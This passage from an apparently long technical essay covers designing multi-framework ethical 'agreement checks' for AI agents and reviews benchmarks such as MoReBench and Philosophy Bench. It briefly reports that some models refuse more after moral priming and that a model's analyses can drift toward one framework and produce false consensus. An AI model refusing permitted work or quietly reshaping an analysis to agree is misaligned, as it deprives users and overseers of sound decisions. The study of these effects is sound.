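Aijaz and colleagues built the longer list for a classifier that identifies which subtheory best fits a case. They collected 450 cases, 30 per subtheory, from a dataset of people's own accounts in online forums, and had the language model DeepSeek write more when they couldn't find enough for a subtheory. The trained classifier was right 88.9 percent of the time. An agreement check could borrow the list but not the classifier, which doesn't rank options. Most of the definitions would also need rewriting. Contractualism, for instance, is described as justifying actions by "mutually acceptable principles", which fits Gauthier's theory as well as Scanlon's.

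A long list of frameworks can make agreement look stronger than it is. The classifier's mistakes fell mostly within a single school, for example between act and preference utilitarianism, or among the Aristotelian, Stoic and Confucian cases. This suggests that some of these theories are near-duplicates, though it doesn't prove that they rank options alike. In the hospital case, the three frameworks' first choices are C, B and B, so one pair out of three matches. Adding a rights-based deontology that also chooses B makes it three pairs out of six, and adding a second such framework makes it six out of ten. This raises the score from 33 to 60 percent, although the consequentialist's reason for the lie is just as good as before.

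A unanimity rule isn't affected by this kind of inflation, because extra copies of deontology can't outvote consequentialism. But it gives every framework on the list a veto. Ethical egoism, one of the fifteen, judges an act by how well it serves the decision-maker's own interests, and it isn't obvious what that means for a scheduling agent. Even if it were, few hospitals would want egoism to block a decision.

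If the panel leaves out a theory, the check can miss an objection that only that theory would raise. Suppose a laboratory's purchasing agent must choose between two suppliers of mice, and the cheaper one keeps them in painful conditions. Gauthier's theory excludes animals from the moral bargain. Scanlon's either leaves them out or lets a trustee object on their behalf, and Kant's bases duties on rational agency, which mice lack. A panel of these three could easily agree on the cheaper supplier. Utilitarianism counts the suffering directly, so adding it would probably cause the check to flag the choice.

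There is a strong case for including virtue ethics because so many philosophers accept it. Its focus on character can reveal that an option is callous even if it breaks no rule and does little harm. But it is hard to get a full ranking from virtue ethics, since a description of a good person doesn't help much in deciding which option should come third and which fourth. The ethics of care, which emphasizes compassion and responding to particular people's needs, has the same problem. Someone applying it might still notice that the less sick patient has to hear bad news from a machine.

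Non-Western traditions need more than a one-line definition. Aijaz and colleagues define Confucian ethics by social harmony and respect. A model given only that definition might approve of the comforting lie, though trustworthiness is also a central Confucian virtue. Some scholars would also dispute classifying Confucian ethics as virtue ethics, because they think it is about social roles. Neither list includes a Buddhist or an African theory. A designer whose system will serve people from these traditions should ask someone who knows each tradition to define it. If nobody can, the designer should leave the tradition out and say so.

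### Whether the frameworks are really rivals

A more basic objection to the list is that every item on it may be a form of consequentialism. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method of building whatever a theory treats as morally relevant into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, no amount of any other good can make up for a broken promise. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Dreier's own thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about the moral status of every act.

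Brown replies that some theories resist the method. He takes consequentialism to require one ranking of all possible outcomes, from which the right acts in any situation are those with the best outcome available. Three kinds of theory don't fit:

- **Theories that give people different aims.** Suppose that in one outcome you violate somebody's right and I violate nobody's, and in another it is the other way round. If each of us must avoid violating rights personally, you should choose the second outcome and I should choose the first. No single ranking recommends both.
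- **Theories that allow moral dilemmas**, in which every option is wrong. A complete ranking of a finite list always has a top.
- **Theories on which an option's status depends on the other options.** Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being that the best option would. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so the last option is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80 and the same option becomes permissible.

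Defenders of the method can handle the first kind by ranking outcomes separately for each person. Brown answers that many different rankings then fit the theory equally well, so there is no longer a single good that everyone should maximize.

An agreement check needs a fixed theory of what is good, even if it doesn't settle what "consequentialism" really means. If the designer only instructs a model to "apply consequentialism", the model can count lies and broken promises as bad consequences and weigh them to match its deontological analysis. The two analyses will then agree, but the designer will learn nothing from the agreement. The revised consequentialism in Ted's case is a small example.

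The objection also affects the coverage argument, which assumes that no two of the theories can be true together. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore criticizes textbooks for treating deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as mutually exclusive. If he is right, adding a credence in deontology to a credence in consequentialism may count some possibilities twice. Assigning credences to specific versions that cannot both be true avoids this. A simple way to show that two versions conflict is to find a case in which they require different acts.

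### Cases that separate the three frameworks

Four well-known cases do this for act utilitarianism, Scanlon's contractualism and a common form of deontology. This form of deontology includes the doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at an innocent person's death, even as a means to something good, but sometimes permits causing a death as a side effect.

In Scanlon's **transmitter room** case, equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones and is giving him very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse in that time. If Jones's hour of pain is as bad as a million viewers each missing fifteen minutes, a utilitarian leaves him there whenever more than a million people are watching. A contractualist compares his pain with each viewer's loss separately and frees him at once. The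 deontologist's answer is less clear. Waiting wouldn't involve attacking Jones or using him, so the answer depends on how strong the duty to help him is.

In the **transplant** case, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A utilitarian who is sure that nobody will find out has to approve, and a deontologist forbids it. Contractualism is harder to apply, because the healthy patient can object to losing a life, but so can each of the other five, and the complaints seem equal. Scanlon suggests that the right principles may involve accepting that the value of saving others doesn't justify killing. The designer has to write this into the definition of contractualism. Otherwise a model might treat the complaints as tied, break the tie by counting lives, and side with the utilitarian.

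The frameworks divide in a similar way over pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley. But the deontologist and Scanlon have different reasons for not pushing. The deontologist can object that the plan uses the man's death as a means, while Scanlon denies that intentions bear directly on whether an act is permissible.

This difference shows up in a variant called Loop, where a side track with one person on it curves back to the main line. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because the trolley hits the one. Scanlon accepts diverting it, while double effect seems to forbid it.

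| Case | Act utilitarianism | Deontology with double effect | Scanlon's contractualism | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter room | Wait, with enough viewers | Probably free Jones | Free Jones | Whether small losses add up |
| Transplant | Kill | Don't kill | Don't kill, if killing is worse than not saving | Killing or failing to save |
| Footbridge | Push | Don't push | Don't push, on the same condition | Harming one person to save five |
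| Loop | Divert | Don't divert | Divert | Whether intentions matter |

Every pair of frameworks disagrees about at least one of these cases, so they can also serve as tests of a finished check.

### Which options to list

A check can only compare the options on its list. Suppose the scheduling agent considers only A, keeping quiet about the error, and D, keeping the booking and reporting the error to staff. All three frameworks prefer D, so the agent reports the error and keeps the booking, and the sicker patient spends several more days in pain. All three frameworks also rank B, the honest reassignment, above D, but the agreement score doesn't show that this better option was left out.

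If the list omits only C, the lie, all three frameworks rank the remaining options B, D, A, and there is no flag. This may be harmless if the hospital already forbids lying to patients. But anyone who wanted fewer flags could get them by removing options from the list.

The original four options have a gap of their own, because the agent could reassign the slot honestly *and* report the error. Call this option E. Suppose the net relief from moving the slot is worth 10, the truth costs the other patient 2, the false story costs 1, and reporting the error is worth 3. The consequentialist totals are then 9 for C, 8 for B, 3 for D and 0 for A. E is worth 10 − 2 + 3 = 11, so it beats the lie, and the other two frameworks would very likely put it first as well. The disagreement is gone. It returns if somebody lists option F, which is to reassign the slot, tell the false story and report the error,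 for a total of 12. (Staff who receive the report might tell the patient what really happened, so the assumption that nobody discovers the lie is harder to defend for F.)

Listing the separate decisions first helps to avoid such gaps. Here the decisions are who gets the slot (two choices), what the other patient hears (the truth, the false story or nothing) and whether staff learn of the error (two choices). That makes twelve combinations, and a person can strike out the ones that make no sense. The list should also include waiting, asking somebody and, when people have equal claims, a lottery. If a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five swimmers or a rock with one, some contractualists would toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance, but the analysis can't support that answer if the only options listed are the two rocks.

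Yes-or-no questions are especially likely to leave out options. Scenarios in *MoReBench* present two possible actions by default. In one scenario, the question is whether an AI tutor at a chess academy should gradually reduce its move suggestions because students have come to depend on them. The model GPT-5-mini recommended the reduction but also proposed giving hints in place of moves and sharing the academy's few headsets more equally. Sharing the headsets addresses a complaint about unequal access that neither a yes nor a no would address.

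The list of options also affects how often frameworks disagree. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares a utilitarian rule, which adds up the benefits to three equal groups, with a contractualist rule, which multiplies them. If one proposal gives the groups 101, 101 and 1, and another gives each of them 51, the sums are 203 and 153, but the products are 10,201 and 132,651, so the utilitarian rule chooses the first proposal and the contractualist rule chooses the second. When every benefit had to be 1, 51 or 101, the rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8 percent. When benefits could take any value from 1 to 101, they disagreed about 17 percent of the time. The multiplying rule is closer to a bargain than to Scanlon's test, so these rates don't carry over to the hospital, but they show that a low rate of disagreement may come from the choice of options.

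### Who is affected, and what the facts are

Leaving someone out of the description can affect one framework's verdict more than another's. The omission removes one term, possibly a small one, from a utilitarian total, but it may remove the strongest complaint from a contractualist analysis and so change the verdict. Models do overlook people. In a *MoReBench* dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed to consider the patients. The hospital description mentions only two patients, and if a third person on the waiting list is sicker than both, B breaks the hospital's own rule.

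Descriptions of the options need to give probabilities as numbers, because calling discovery "unlikely" doesn't determine which option a consequentialist should rank first. Suppose, as before, that the lie is better than the truth by 1 unit, and that discovery would reduce trust by 50 units. The lie is then still better only if the chance of discovery is below 2 percent.

A contractualist's verdict can also depend on whether people's complaints are compared before or after the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case by Sophia Reibetanz in which a hundred people work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Another person, Z, can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia. If Z doesn't, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. If the pneumonia counts as 1, the injury counts as 10, so a utilitarian tells Z to disarm the mine. A contractualist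 who compares complaints afterwards agrees, because the injured worker's complaint of 10 is larger than Z's complaint of 1. A contractualist who compares them beforehand lets Z refuse, because each worker faces only a 1 percent chance of injury and so has a complaint of 0.1.

Looking at outcomes has problems too, because it seems to make driving impermissible. A pedestrian killed by a careful driver would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. Scanlon looked at outcomes in 1998 but has since moved away from that approach. Whichever approach the designer chooses, the description of the options should include both the individual risks and the expected number of injuries, so that its wording doesn't decide the matter.

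### A specification to fill in

The designer should complete these entries before seeing any rankings. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust a definition or drop an option until the frameworks agree.

| Entry | What to write | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Theories | The exact version of each, including what is good, which duties give way, whether complaints add up and how to treat risk | Hedonistic act utilitarianism; deontology with double effect and a ban on lying to patients; Scanlon's contractualism, with no adding up and risks judged beforehand |
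| Separating cases | One case for each pair of theories | Transmitter room, transplant, Loop |
| Theories left out | Their names and the total credence in them | Virtue ethics, care ethics and others: 0.1 |
| Options | The separate decisions and their sensible combinations, plus waiting and asking a person | Who gets the slot, what the other patient hears, whether staff learn of the error |
| Those affected | Everyone with something to gain or lose, and how much | Both patients, others on the waiting list, staff, future patients |
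| Facts | Each fact or probability, with its source | Effect of the delay (doctor); authority to move bookings (hospital policy); chance that a lie is discovered (manager's estimate, as a percentage) |
| Approval | Who approved the entries, and when | The scheduling manager, before the first run |

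## Benchmarks that test models on several frameworks

Once the specification is complete, the designer needs a model that can apply it. The ideal evidence that a model can do so would be a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) that measured how often each model ranks options as competent philosophers would under each theory. No published benchmark seems to do that. Existing ones measure related abilities, such as predicting popular judgements or mentioning the points an expert would raise, and a model can do well on these but still rank the options badly.

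### Labels from crowdworkers

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, an influential early benchmark, in 2020. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) lists its parts as commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Crowdworkers supplied the labels. In the deontology part, for example, a model decides whether an excuse for not doing a task is reasonable. In the utilitarian part, it picks which of two short situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

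Rating one person's well-being is only the first step of a utilitarian analysis. In the transmitter room case, a model with this skill would rate Jones's shocks as worse than missing part of a match, but it might not add up the viewers' losses as a utilitarian would. A high score on the utilitarian part of ETHICS is therefore weak evidence that a model can write the consequentialist analysis, although some researchers have since trained systems on these labels to represent the theories.

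In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) apply the contrast between popular opinion and ethical theory to test design. A model can predict how a population would judge a moral question without being able to derive a judgement from a theory's principles with a valid justification, or the reverse.

Most evaluations don't test the second task. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test verdicts, and 52 (75 percent) compare the verdicts with a reference standard, which may come from crowdworkers or experts. Only 13 (19 percent) test steerability, which is how well a prompt can move a model from one moral outlook to another. An agreement check depends completely on steerability, because one model must reason as a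 utilitarian and then as a deontologist.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about hard moral questions and no method of combining their opinions is clearly right. This objection is weaker against a test of fidelity. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the hospital may lie can still agree that Scanlon's theory doesn't let small complaints add up. They may disagree about other implications of the theory, and a good test would have to record those disagreements.

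### How MoReBench scores reasoning

*MoReBench*, published in October 2025, uses experts instead of crowdworkers and scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Its 53 experts had training in moral philosophy, and 64 percent of them had doctorates. For each of 1,000 scenarios, one expert wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should include or avoid, and a second expert revised it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 per scenario. In 59 percent of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act on its own, as the scheduling agent does.

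Every criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones should score 100, and one that does the reverse should score 0. (The printed equation runs from −1 to 1 instead, so the example below follows the description in words.) To get the score, add up the weights of the positive criteria that the response meets and the negative criteria that it avoids, ignoring minus signs, and divide by the total of all the weights. A very short rubric for the hospital case might look like this:

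| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the delay means days of pain for the sicker patient | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers whether the other patient has a claim to the truth | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Explains how it weighs honesty against distress | +2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends hiding the error from everyone | −3 | No | 3 |

The response earns 8 of 10 points and scores 80. If it had recommended hiding the error, it would have scored 50. A blank page would score 30, because it doesn't recommend hiding the error. In the actual benchmark, the negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank page would score about 10.

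The example is designed so that the score doesn't depend on whether the response ranks B or C first. To test the rubrics, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. A rubric that treats both conclusions equally is a fair way to score open-ended moral reasoning, but it can't show whether a utilitarian analysis reached the utilitarian answer. Some criteria would even penalize an analysis that follows its framework faithfully. One rubric, about a climbing expedition with a sick team member, deducts points for claiming that either pushing on or turning back is "universally the correct option", a claim a strict Kantian might well make.

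The experts' scores also help interpret the models' scores. If both sets of scores are on the same scale, careful 500-word arguments by trained philosophers met little more than half of the weighted criteria, so a model that scores 60 isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

GPT-oss-120b, a language model, grades each response by answering yes or no for each criterion. *MoReBench* compared its answers with an expert's on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. It used the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses criteria the response meets or credits criteria the response doesn't meet, and averaged the score over the yes and no answers. GPT-oss-120b scored 77.2 overall and 76.3 on its worst category. The best judge, GPT-5, scored about one point higher on the worst category but cost \$156 to run on the test set, compared with \$1.91 for GPT-oss-120b.

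A second human expert had an F1 score of only 74.9 against the first, so the automated judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. *MoReBench* also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the two experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is hard to reconcile with the F1 score, which would imply a kappa of about 0.5 if both experts marked criteria as met at similar rates. Either way, the judge makes many individual mistakes. Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of criteria, but a consistent bias towards one model's style wouldn't.

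The usual leaderboards are little help in choosing a model for this task. Scores for final answers correlated at between −0.12 and 0.43 with four popular measures of user preference, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones from the same family. The models were weakest at explaining how different moral considerations weigh against each other, where they satisfied 65 percent of the criteria, compared with 85 percent for avoiding harmful advice. This weighing also determines the order of the middle options in a ranking.

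The benchmark has a second version, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies each score by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. Both versions can score a model's thinking traces, the working text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. On these traces, Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on the regular version (50.9 to 61.3) but higher on the hard one (40.0 to 15.7), mainly because its traces were a third as long. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a correction rewards minimal responses that satisfy the rubric without exposing their reasoning. This makes the hard version a poor guide for an agreement check, because a hospital manager who has to review a flagged case needs that reasoning.

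In another experiment, the team replaced three models' thinking traces with arguments by human experts to test whether the written reasoning affects the decision. The models changed their choice in 1 to 10 percent of cases when the expert argued for their original choice, and in 81 to 92 percent when the expert argued for the opposite one. The decision follows the written reasoning, so improving a framework analysis should improve the ranking at the end of it. However, a persuasive but unfaithful analysis will usually determine the ranking too.

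### Scores under a named theory

The part of *MoReBench* closest to an agreement check is its set of 150 theory cases, which ask for reasoning and a decision under one named theory. The experts who wrote these rubrics had instructions to reason solely within the same theory. The averages for 14 models were:

| Theory | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
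| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

*MoReBench* emphasizes the thinking traces, but the final answers matter more to a designer because the check will compare those. Scores for the two differ widely in some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35 on its traces and 73 on its answers. Companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of the traces, and a summary naturally leaves out points that the rubric rewards.

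The team suggests that models do best on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because those theories are common in academic writing, or because of how companies train models on human preferences. Another possibility is that the contractualist cases were harder or their rubrics stricter. Each scenario belongs to only one theory, so the utilitarian score comes from 30 scenarios and the contractualist score from 30 others, with different rubrics. The team's statistical test found highly significant differences between theories, but it treated the 14 models as the sample. It therefore shows that these models tend to do worse on the same sets of cases, not that another 30 contractualist cases would give the same result.

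This problem matters less for comparing models with each other, because they all faced the same cases. A check that uses three theories is only as good as its worst analysis, so a designer might compare models on their lowest score:

| Model | Utilitarian | Kantian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81.3 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
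| Qwen3-235B | 81.8 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 76.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 65.4 |

Every model scored lowest on contractualism, including the eight not shown in the table. Qwen3-235B has the highest utilitarian score of the group, but its contractualist score is six points lower. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores are closer together. Claude scored low partly because its answers were about half the average length.

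Newer models have since replaced all of these 2025 models, so the table is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to choosing a model. A model with a high score may also drift from one framework to another as it reasons. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this drift using the same five theories.

### Are the rubrics too strict?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. An expert writing a rubric tries to list everything that might matter, whereas a model answering a question picks out a line of argument. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 cases and had the benchmark's own judge check how many of the experts' points those rubrics included.

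Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points, weighted by importance. When the same models simply analysed the cases, they scored 68 to 72 percent. The models also raised relevant points that the experts had missed. On a set of cases chosen to favour the experts, model rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as human ones.

The researchers then looked at the wording of the human criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should fit most good responses, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark as breaking this rule, often because they included extra conditions. It proposed new wordings, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the revised rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

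The first result is good evidence that a low score on MoReBench doesn't mean a model is unaware of the missing considerations. But it is suspicious that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86 percent of the experts' points, nearly as many as GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. Another explanation is that any long list of generic considerations will match most rubrics. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organizing them into a valid argument are different tasks, and that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

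Some increase in scores was inevitable under the revised rubrics, because broader criteria are easier to meet. The revision also makes the benchmark less useful for choosing a model. Few designers would consider Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, as suitable for a hospital as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it scores slightly higher on the new rubrics (89.0 versus 88.9).

Neither result is about applying a named theory, because Zhu and Lazar used only the cases for which experts wrote theory-neutral rubrics. The theory rubrics may have similar faults, in which case the scores for contractualism and the other theories are too low. But broadening their criteria in the same way could stop them from testing whether a response applies the theory. For example, a rubric for a contractualist analysis of the transmitter room should require the response to compare Jones's pain with each individual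 viewer's loss, not with the viewers' combined loss. That criterion is included because it is specific to one line of argument. If it were broadened to "considers everyone affected", a utilitarian analysis would also meet it.

The newer models' scores don't show much progress either. On the original rubrics, GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6, all below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.1. The newer models are much more capable than their predecessors in most other ways, so the lower scores probably reflect the benchmark more than the models' moral reasoning.

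### Which way a model leans

A model's actions can also favour one theory, whatever it writes when asked for an analysis. *Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) puts models in 100 workplace scenarios with simulated tools, such as a customer database or a code repository. In every scenario, the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. Brady and Mandel described three to five kinds of response to each scenario in advance. They gave the label +1 to consequentialist responses, −1 to deontological ones and 0 to compromises that both theories could endorse. Refusals, evasions and incompetent attempts count as botched and get no label.

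Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the record of what the tested model did and choose the description that fits by majority vote. They see the descriptions but not the labels, so they can't simply favor a theory by name.

Suppose a model botches 20 of 100 scenarios and gives 20 consequentialist responses, 50 deontological ones and 10 compromises in the rest. Its average label is (20 − 50) / 80 = −0.375, a clear deontological leaning. Brady and Mandel then multiply this average by the share of scenarios that the model didn't botch, which gives −0.375 × 0.8 = −0.3. This adjustment keeps a model from looking principled just because it refused the hard cases.

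According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, recent Claude models lean furthest towards deontology. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of requests that would violate a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Such leanings don't necessarily affect how well a model reasons. *MoReBench* found no significant correlation between 14 models' value priorities and their scores, although with so few models, only a strong correlation would have been significant.

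The results on priming matter more for an agreement check. Priming means telling the model in its system prompt to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way. Deontological priming made models much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, while consequentialist priming had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, but it also refused more often after any kind of moral priming. The Decoder gives no figures for these effects.

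If the same asymmetry occurs when models write framework analyses, it will produce false consensus. In the hospital case, a model that doesn't fully follow its consequentialist instructions might rank B first instead of the lie, and the check would let the decision through. Choosing a model that is easy to steer on average wouldn't prevent this, so a designer should measure the shift in each direction separately.

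The problem may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, a model that already leans towards consequentialism has little room to move further that way, which could account for some of the asymmetry. Second, *Philosophy Bench* measures actions, while an agreement check needs only the model's explanation of what a framework recommends. A model that refuses to hand over confidential customer data may still be able to explain why a consequentialist would hand it over.

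### Knowing the textbook arguments

Kierans and colleagues have also tried to separate a model's reasoning from its values. For *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), they extracted arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The test gives a model either the premises or the conclusion of an argument, and the model has to supply the missing part. Another model then compares the answer with the reference version.

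Twelve models got low F1 scores, between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of the shortfall came from the answer format. Models listed several possible conclusions when the reference had one, or split a conclusion into two correct halves and got no credit for either. When the researchers told models how many premises to supply, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models gained about as much. Under one fixed set of instructions, the average for five newer models rose from 0.51 to 0.58. There is no human score for comparison, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human grader.

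Removing the encyclopedia passage barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it, apparently because they already knew the arguments. This suggests that they know two of the three frameworks in the check (contractualism isn't included), but a model could recite the standard argument about the experience machine and still misjudge a double-booked appointment. Small changes to the instructions can move a score by 0.15, so a designer should test every candidate model with the exact prompt that the check will use.

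### The missing benchmark

None of these benchmarks has experts rank the same options under several frameworks. *MoReBench* uses experts, but each of its theory cases uses only one theory. *Philosophy Bench* comes closer, because its labels show which responses each of two theories supports. But it doesn't rank all the responses, its labels come from the two people who built it, and it leaves out contractualism.

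The benchmark's scenarios could still serve as a rough test of whether a check flags anything, since every one was written to contain a conflict. The compromise responses complicate this, because if both theories would rank the compromise first, the check is right not to flag the case. It would likewise be right to pass option E in the hospital case, where the agent reassigns the slot honestly and reports the error.

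Two other recent works come close to filling the gap. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores people's and models' answers to dilemmas against separate deontological, utilitarian and virtue criteria. GPT-5's answers averaged 93, 85 and 89 out of 100, and the human answers averaged 77, 74 and 73. The scores measure how acceptable an answer is under each theory, but they don't rank a fixed list of options. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) pairs each dilemma in its training prompts with one of five frameworks and asks for a recommendation "strictly through the framework". The prompts might be worth reusing, but they include no expert rankings to compare the recommendations with.

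Kierans and colleagues reviewed nine existing benchmarks and call for exactly this sort of expert data. They want it to cover straightforward applications of a theory as well as conflicts between its principles. A hospital doesn't have to wait for them. About fifty cases would be enough for a useful first test, and they could be divided in this way:

| Kind of case | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
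| The theories have different first choices | 20 | Whether the check flags real conflicts |
| The theories share a first choice for different reasons | 15 | Whether the check lets agreement through |
| The theories share a first choice but order the rest differently | 10 | Whether the analyses get the whole ranking right |
| A decisive fact is missing | 5 | Whether the model notices that it can't rank the options yet |

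The last group of papers tests whether a model can identify when it needs more information. These tests are useful, but only 3 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed include them.

For the twenty conflict cases, the designer can adapt the transmitter room, transplant, footbridge and Loop to the agent's line of work, keeping the feature that makes the theories disagree. The transmitter room could become a choice between one patient's painful wait and a minor delay for several hundred others. The new settings are useful because a model will have been trained on many discussions of the original cases and could repeat the standard answers from memory. Each case needs four options, stated facts and probabilities, and the exact versions of the theories in the specification. The designer shouldn't publish the cases, because later models could then be trained on them.

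Three experts should rank the options under each theory, working alone. They needn't believe the theory, but they should know it well enough to defend it, because a critic may apply a caricature. Each theory should have different experts, so that nobody adjusts one ranking to fit another. For each case, an expert gives a ranking with ties allowed, a two-sentence reason and any fact that would change the order. Fifty cases, three theories and three experts per theory make 450 rankings. At fifteen minutes per ranking, each of the nine experts would need about twelve and a half hours.

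The three experts on a theory won't always agree. Four options form six pairs, and the simplest rule is to count a pair as settled only if all three experts rank it the same way. In the hospital case, the contractualists would probably agree that B beats A but might disagree about whether the lie is worse than the acknowledged delay. The model shouldn't lose points for either answer on that second pair. Three people guessing at random would agree on a quarter of the pairs, so someone should also read the experts' reasons and discard any pair where those reasons are incompatible. If most pairs under a theory are unsettled, the definition of that theory is too vague to use, and the designer should fix it before attributing poor results to any model.

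Fifty cases are enough to identify a bad model but too few to show which of two good models is better. A model that names the right first choice in 40 of 50 cases has an estimated fidelity of 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. A check that flags all twenty conflict cases in the test could still miss as many as one in seven conflicts in other cases.

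The set can also measure the fidelity of the analyses in cases where they agree, which no current benchmark does. Suppose the model's three first choices match in all 25 cases where they should, but also in 6 of the 20 conflict cases, because its utilitarian analysis copied the other two. The utilitarian analysis is then right in only 25 of the 31 cases where the analyses agree, or 81 percent. With the credences used earlier, utilitarianism contributes 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.29 to the guarantee instead of 0.36, and the total drops from 0.9 to 0.83. Conflicts would probably be much rarer at a real appointment desk than in this test, so the loss there would be smaller. The designer can estimate it by weighting each group of cases by how often that kind appears in the hospital's own records.

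## Obtaining framework analyses from a model and testing their reliability

After choosing a model and collecting test cases, the designer has to write the prompts that produce the rankings. Small choices in those prompts can change a model's answer, and even a well-written analysis may have little to do with the ranking that follows it. The designer therefore has to check that the rankings stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and that they follow from the framework.

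### The elicitation procedure

1. **Write out the theory.** The prompt should contain the exact version from the specification. A model that receives only a name, such as "contractualism", has to pick a version itself.
2. **Start a new conversation for each framework.** A model that can see its deontological analysis while writing the next one may repeat the conclusion or exaggerate the contrast.
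3. **Give every framework the same facts, word for word.** Otherwise a disagreement about the facts can look like a disagreement between theories. If a fact is missing, the model should name it instead of inventing it.
4. **Ask for the analysis before the ranking.** A model that answers first can fit its reasons to the answer.
5. **Ask for a full ranking, with ties allowed.** In the hospital case, first choices alone would hide the disagreement between deontology and contractualism over silence and the lie.
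6. **Ask for the decisive consideration.** This is the fact or principle without which a different option would come first. It gives the designer a claim to test.
7. **Show the options in both orders.** Some models favor an option because of its place in the list.
8. **Repeat each run.** The same prompt can produce different rankings, and a single run can't reveal this.

For the contractualist analysis, the instructions might read:

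> Rank the four options by Scanlon's contractualism, whether or not you accept it. An act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. For each option, find the person with the strongest complaint. Compare complaints one person at a time and never add them together. Judge a risk by each person's chance of harm before the outcome is known. Use only the facts below, and name any missing fact that would change the order. Write the analysis first, then the full ranking, with ties where the theory doesn't rank one option above another. Finally, name the consideration that decides first place.

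Reversing the list A, B, C, D puts every pair of options in the opposite order, but B and C stay in the middle. With the orders B, D, A, C and C, A, D, B added, each option appears once in every position. Three frameworks, four orders and three runs of each make 36 analyses per decision. That is reasonable for testing, but a busy appointment desk might use only the first two orders and run each once, which makes six.

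### How much wording and order matter

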